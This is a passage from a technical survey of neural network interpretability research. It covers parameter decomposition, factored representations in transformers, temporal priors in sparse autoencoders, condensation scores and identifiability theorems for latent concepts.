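A mechanism can involve several weight matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also group subcomponents into larger components. They choose the grouping that minimizes

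Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of token positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ is its total rank. A group counts as important whenever any of its members is.

The two terms correspond to two kinds of reader. A reader who studies the whole dataset can learn the dictionary once and then needs only log₂ k bits to identify each important group. A reader who sees a single example needs the contents of each group, whose length grows with the group's rank. The weight α determines how much the second reader matters.

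If two rank-one subcomponents are important equally often, and one is important a fraction c of the time that the other is, merging them shortens the description when

α < c/(1 − c) × ½ log₂ k

With 10,000 groups, a subcomponent for rain and one for wind should merge if α is below 27, provided each is important 80% of the time that the other is. If they are independent and each is important 10% of the time, they should merge only if α is below 0.74.

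The weight α can't be the literal number of bits in a rank-one matrix, because subcomponents would then hardly ever merge. At 8 bits per number, a rank-one piece of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes about 30,000 bits, so two such pieces would merge only if they occurred together more than 99.97% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues instead choose α according to how often two subcomponents should occur together before they merge. They found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping and seldom used the groups in their analysis.

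For the same pattern of rain and wind, the features that the shortest description picks out depend on whether we describe the network's activations or its weights. The shortest code for the activations adds a feature for texts with both rain and wind. Grouping the weights can join rain and wind into a single component. To make rain and wind conditionally independent, we have to condition on something like a storm, which is neither a combination of features nor a group of weights.

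### What should the description describe?

An SAE gives a short description of a network's activations, and parameter decomposition gives a short description of the weights that matter for each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, the sequence of nonlinear steps that turns an input into an output. As Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, a computation with few active weights isn't necessarily simple, because those weights can still interact in complicated ways through the network's nonlinear functions.

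The diagrams in their paper show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody could calculate the network's output from the diagrams alone. A complete explanation would also have to state the function that connects the subcomponents. Early tests suggest that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, though Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence far from definitive.

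They treat low rank and infrequent use as stand-ins for computational simplicity, but have no reason to think these are the best ones. The frequency loss fixes one known failure of rank, where a single rank-one matrix contains two unrelated circuits, but there may be other failures that nobody has noticed. Finding a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is remains an open problem.

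## Do neural networks represent the factors that conditional independence picks out?

Researchers apply SAEs and parameter decomposition to a network after training, so the features they find partly reflect the method. Another approach is to train a network on data with known latents and see how its activations represent them.

### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

To predict the next token, a network has to track what the earlier tokens imply about the later ones. If the text depends on hidden states, this means tracking the probability of each state. A network can represent several latents jointly or in factored form. Suppose a text has a topic, animals or tools, and a tense, past or present. A joint representation contains the probabilities of all four combinations, which takes three numbers because the probabilities add up to 1. A factored representation contains only the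 probability of animals and the probability of past tense. These two numbers determine all four probabilities if topic and tense are independent given the text so far.

This condition is the reverse of mediation, because it requires the latents to be independent given the observables. Latents that start out independent may not satisfy it. For example, two fair coin flips are independent, but they become dependent once someone knows whether they match.

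In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which representation training produces. They ran five hidden processes side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations became a single token, identified only by a number, with nothing to mark its five parts. They then trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token.

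For each process, the information from the past is a vector of three numbers with one constraint, so it varies in two dimensions. A factored representation of all five processes therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, and a joint one needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Because activations may vary very little along some dimensions, the researchers counted how many dimensions it took to explain 95% of the variance. By this measure, the joint representation would need 135 dimensions and the factored one would still need 10.

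The untrained network needed about 100 dimensions, and the trained one needed 11. The main network's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 gave similar results. A linear function of the activations also recovered the probabilities for each process.

The researchers then varied one process at a time while holding the symbols of the other four fixed. The dimensions needed for each process's activations added up to 14, while the activations for all five together needed 12, so the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. This division was already present in the vectors that the network assigns to individual tokens, before any layer had combined information from different positions.

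In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain, in which the symbol from one process changed how the next process behaved. The processes were no longer independent in the data as a whole, but were still independent given the tokens, because each token reveals all five symbols. The activations needed 10 dimensions. Unlike ordinary independent component analysis, factoring therefore doesn't require latents that are unrelated to each other.

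In these results, independence allows a representation with fewer dimensions, but not one that takes fewer bits to encode. When the processes are independent given the tokens, the 10 numbers determine all 242, so ideal codes for the two representations have the same length. The factored representation is more economical only under a measure that counts dimensions as well as bits.

### When the factors are not quite independent

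Shai and colleagues replaced a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones to make the two aims compete. A reader who can't tell which tokens are random can no longer treat the processes separately. The table shows why with an example in which all four combinations of topic and tense are equally likely and the reader receives the report "animals, past". In the first row, errors affect the topic and the tense independently, each 10% of the time. In the second row, a random combination replaces the whole report 20% of the time.

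| Type of error | Animals, past | Animals, present | Tools, past | Tools, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Random replacement of the whole report | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probabilities of animals and past tense are both 0.9 in each row. In the first row, these two probabilities determine the rest. In the second, the topic and the tense have 0.09 bits of mutual information, because if the report is wrong about one, it was probably random and gives no information about the other. A factored representation leaves out this dependence, and discarding it once lengthens the best code for the rest of the text by at most 0.09 bits.

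With more than two latents, representing them separately loses information equal to their total correlation given the text so far. A joint representation keeps this information but needs more dimensions, so there is now a tradeoff between using few dimensions and predicting accurately.

Within a few hundred training steps, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions at every noise level from 0.1% to 50%. They expanded later, as training continued to improve the predictions. With up to 5% noise, the final representation was close to the one learned without noise. With 10% or more, it used noticeably more dimensions, though even at 50% it was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

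Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a tendency of training to favor factored representations even when they predict less well. There may be a simpler explanation. The separate processes probably account for most of what makes the tokens predictable, so a network trained by any method that reduces the largest errors first would learn the processes before learning how they depend on each other. The measure of dimension could also miss information about the dependence if it lies in directions that explain less than 5% of the variance.

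Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary, gave weaker results. A simple recurrent network with 32 numbers in its summary needed about 10 dimensions, like the transformer, but one with 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate type of recurrent network, also used more dimensions, even with 32 numbers. All of these networks were still closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. The researchers leave the cause of the difference open.

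The larger limitation is that the data were synthetic. The researchers knew the five processes and could look for each one, but nobody has a list of the latents behind ordinary text. Shai and colleagues think the result plausibly extends to large language models, where the savings in dimensions would be greater. But finding the subspaces without knowing the factors would require new tools.

Two later papers extend the result. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers two agents that respond to each other's actions. It proves that if the probabilities for the two agents start out factored, they stay factored, and it finds separate linear representations of the two agents in trained transformers. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on ordinary text, using variables that the experimenters specify. It finds that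 joint states combine roughly by addition, but some of the subspaces aren't perpendicular and contain overlapping information. So the geometry found in the synthetic experiments may hold only partly for models trained on ordinary text.

### Independence between positions in a text

The factors in these experiments occupy planes, within which many directions are meaningful. An ordinary SAE describes activations by separate directions, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point to growing evidence that many concepts don't have this form. SAEs also rely on an assumption about time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive it from the training objective, which adds up a separate penalty R for the features z at each token. If we read the penalty as the negative log of a prior, as in sparse coding, the sum becomes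 a product:

p(z1, ..., zT) ∝ exp(−λR(z1)) × ... × exp(−λR(zT))

Under this prior, the features at each position are independent of those at every other position and have the same distribution. A text about animals usually stays about animals, so the assumption is false for topics. In a text of 100 noiseless tokens with a single topic, a code based on this prior uses 100 bits for the topic, although 1 bit would be enough. The description length of an MDL-SAE, which counts the active features on every token, has the same problem.

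Lubana and colleagues measured how badly the assumption fits real activations. In two language models, the activations at the preceding 500 positions accounted for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. The number of dimensions in use also grew as the text went on, whereas under the prior, about as many features should be active at the end of a text as at the beginning.

An SAE can still learn features that persist, but this prior does not favor them. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if activations vary continuously in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, some neighboring activations must have different sets of active features. This may be another cause of feature splitting.

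Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier positions and a new part described with a few sparse features. Only the new part has to be independent over time. This resembles a code that sends the topic once and then only what each token adds. The researchers acknowledge that even the new parts may not be independent.

They compared the method with three types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The method explained about as much of the variance as the best SAE on stories (73% against 72%), web text and code. The methods differed much more in their latents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the method's predictable part and the slowly changing component of the activations was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the SAEs. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same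 event and changed between events.

The method also did better on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE features followed the misleading one. These tests suggest that the right independence assumption matters for finding concepts that span more than one word, though the experimenters chose tasks in which context was important.

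Other researchers build persistence into the SAE itself. Temporal SAEs reserve some features for high-level concepts and train those features to have similar values on nearby tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead learns a separate timescale for each feature, so nobody has to decide in advance which features should persist.

### Condensation scores for trained networks

Condensation also counts a topic only once if several tokens share it, so its scores could show whether a network's features have this structure. In 2026, one researcher ran what seems to have been the first such test, on several small problems.

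The first obstacle is that condensation requires specifying which tokens each latent contributes to, and an SAE doesn't provide this. The researcher trained a tiny transformer on the three noiseless tokens, and a linear function of its activations recovered the topic perfectly. One way to assign the topic to tokens is to delete it from the activations and see which predictions get worse. This worsens the predictions of tokens 2 and 3 but not token 1, because the network predicts token 1 before it has any information about the topic. The result is the imperfect arrangement in which only tokens 2 and 3 share the topic. The researcher therefore assigned each feature to the tokens with which it had mutual information, which correctly assigned the topic to all three.

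The main experiments compared features from an SAE, from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and from random directions. The researcher turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable with a threshold, kept the most informative ones, and measured how many bits they saved compared with storing every token whole.

In the first experiment, the data had eight tokens and seven known concepts. One concept contributed to all eight tokens, two to four tokens each, and four to two tokens each. The SAE's features achieved 86% of the possible saving. They scored best when each was active 15% of the time, the same rate as the real concepts. PCA and random directions did much worse.

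On the openings of simple children's stories, the SAE again came first, PCA second and random directions last, but the differences were smaller. The SAE's best feature was active for "once upon a time there was a", and PCA's best feature showed whether the last word was a function word such as "the" or "of".

The order changed, with PCA scoring better than the SAE, on a task in which GPT-2 saw five random words followed by the first of them again. The concept shared by the first and last positions is the identity of the repeated word. There were 50 possible words, so specifying it takes log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. The researcher allowed each method four yes-or-no features. The SAE's features recognized four individual words, which gives only 0.56 bits about the word's identity. The PCA features were each active for about a fifth of the words, so together they could carry up to 2.9 bits. PCA's lead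 shrank when the pool had eight words.

The limit of four features matters a lot because fifty features, one for each word, would identify the word completely. The researcher considers this a case of feature splitting that condensation should penalize. But in Eisenstat's theory, everything that contributes to exactly the same tokens forms a single latent, so the fifty features would score the same as one feature with fifty values. A penalty appears only if we encode the fifty features separately, which takes 7.07 bits instead of 5.64. Condensation determines which tokens should share information, but not how to divide that information into features.

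In three control experiments, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the tokens whole. One used sentences in which every blank was filled independently, so the blanks shared nothing. Another used two-digit addition, which GPT-2 can't do, so its activations didn't contain the carried digit. The third used random 12-token passages from the web. Ordinary text contains shared concepts, but the third token, for example, has no fixed role across passages, so the concepts aren't tied to particular positions. Observables based on grammar, such as subjects and verbs, might give a different result.

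These scores rank methods for finding features, and the ranking held up when the researcher varied the settings. The scores don't test Eisenstat's agreement theorem, which predicts that sets of latents with good scores approximately match. One could test it by training two SAEs from different random starting points, checking that both score well, and measuring how much uncertainty one set of latents leaves about the other.

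Such a test has to compare information, not just directions. McCann (2026) studied transformers that learned the same function from different starting points. By the usual measure, 98% of their SAE features matched. Yet an SAE trained on one network reconstructed the other's activations so badly that the explained variance was negative. The networks differed by an almost random rotation. Once McCann estimated this rotation from a single batch of activations, features from one network worked in the other. A rotation doesn't change how much information the activations contain, so entropy would be a better test of agreement than the angle between vectors.

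### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Experiments can't show whether every well-trained language model must represent the concepts behind its text. Identifiability theorems address this by showing what a model must have learned about certain latents if the text came from them.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts c generates both a context x and the next token y:

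p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x|c) p(y|c)

The concepts are therefore a mediator between the context and the next token. They can depend on one another in any way. A language model turns the context into a vector f(x) and gives each possible next token a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where g(y) is a vector for that token. If the model has learned the true probabilities, we can equate the two expressions, take logarithms, and subtract the equation for one token from the equations for the others. Solving for f(x) gives

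f(x) ≈ A [log p(c1|x), ..., log p(cℓ|x)] + b

where c1 to cℓ are all possible combinations of concepts, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The model's representation is thus approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts given the context. This would help to explain why researchers can often read a concept off a network's activations with a linear function, or change it by adding a vector.

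The approximation needs several assumptions besides perfect training:

- **Diversity.** Enough tokens must have sufficiently different vectors g(y) for the equations to have a unique solution.
- **Near-invertibility.** The context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts.
- **Small changes between tokens.** Switching from one of these tokens to another must have little effect on the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not we also know the context.

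The second assumption is reasonable for the topic of a long text, but less so for a writer's unspoken intentions, which Liu and colleagues themselves say the text may not reveal.

The theorem also doesn't determine how to divide a combination into separate concepts. Suppose we describe texts by their topic and by whether topic and tense "match", meaning animals with past or tools with present. This gives the same four combinations as topic and tense, with the same probabilities, so all the theorem's assumptions still hold. As with nonlinear factors, a guarantee about the whole set of latents doesn't identify which individual latents are the concepts.

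Another difficulty is that 27 yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, far more than the number of dimensions in a model's representation, so we can't recover the probability of every combination from it. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the context alone almost determines the concepts. The joint probabilities then separate into probabilities for individual concepts, and the matrix needs only 54 columns. Shai and colleagues found the same kind of reduction in going from a joint to a factored representation.

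Liu and colleagues tested consequences of their theorem on 27 sets of word pairs, where the words in each pair differ in one concept, such as gender. In several families of language models, the direction that separated the two sides of a pair aligned with the difference between their representations, and much less with the differences for other concepts. Some of this alignment is expected, because both directions come from the same pairs. They also looked for the SAE feature that correlated most strongly with each concept. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types of SAE they trained, and was highest for a version they had modified to allow for dependence between concepts.

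Another theorem shows that individual concepts can be identified, but it requires labeled data. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, consider images from several known classes. They assume that each image determines all its concepts, and that the concepts that vary between classes are independent within each class. For example, "wings" and "feathers" go together in animals generally, but may be independent among birds. The independence assumption won't always hold, since heavier birds, for instance, tend to have longer wings.

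Suppose the class "shark" involves the concepts predator, sleek body and ocean, and the class "turtle" involves ocean and shell. Comparing the two classes separates predator and sleek body from the other concepts, but not from each other. To identify a concept on its own, we need a set of classes in which only one involves that concept and the rest together involve every other concept. Zheng and colleagues prove that if every concept meets this condition, we can recover each one, except for its order in the list and a transformation of its scale. The condition may fail if dog breeds differ only in overlapping traits such as "barks" and "furry".

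The proof relies on simplicity as well as independence to pick out the concepts. Among the models that fit the data, it covers only those with no more links between classes and concepts than the true model has. This limits the number of links, not the total number of bits. In experiments on five image datasets, the method found recognizable concepts such as the sleeve length of a pullover and the heel height of a boot. Zheng and colleagues leave large pretrained models to future work.

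### Looking for natural latents directly

None of these studies measures whether a feature in a trained network is a natural latent. Their conditions only partly overlap with mediation and redundancy. For example, Liu and colleagues assume mediation, but require only that the context and next token together determine the concepts, whereas redundancy would require each to determine the concepts alone.

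The closest test so far is an informal one on networks that generate images from a vector of numbers. A researcher calculated how small changes in the vector affected different parts of an image. Parts that weren't next to each other depended strongly on the same few directions in the vector, and apart from those directions they were roughly independent. When two separately trained networks produced nearly the same image, the ways it could vary were also roughly the same in both. We would expect this if the shared directions were approximate natural latents, but the researcher described the work as rough heuristic testing. An earlier attempt on a classifier of handwritten digits failed because a handful of misclassified or barely classified images dominated the results.

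For language models, one proposal is to find a candidate feature by any method and then check whether it satisfies mediation and redundancy over some choice of observables. To check redundancy, we could run the model on each half of a text separately and see whether the feature takes the same value both times. Mediation is harder to check, because we would have to estimate how much one half still reveals about the other once we know the feature, and there are far too many possible texts to count how often each pair of halves occurs. We could use the model's own probabilities instead of counts, but the result would then describe the text the model predicts, which may differ from the text people write.
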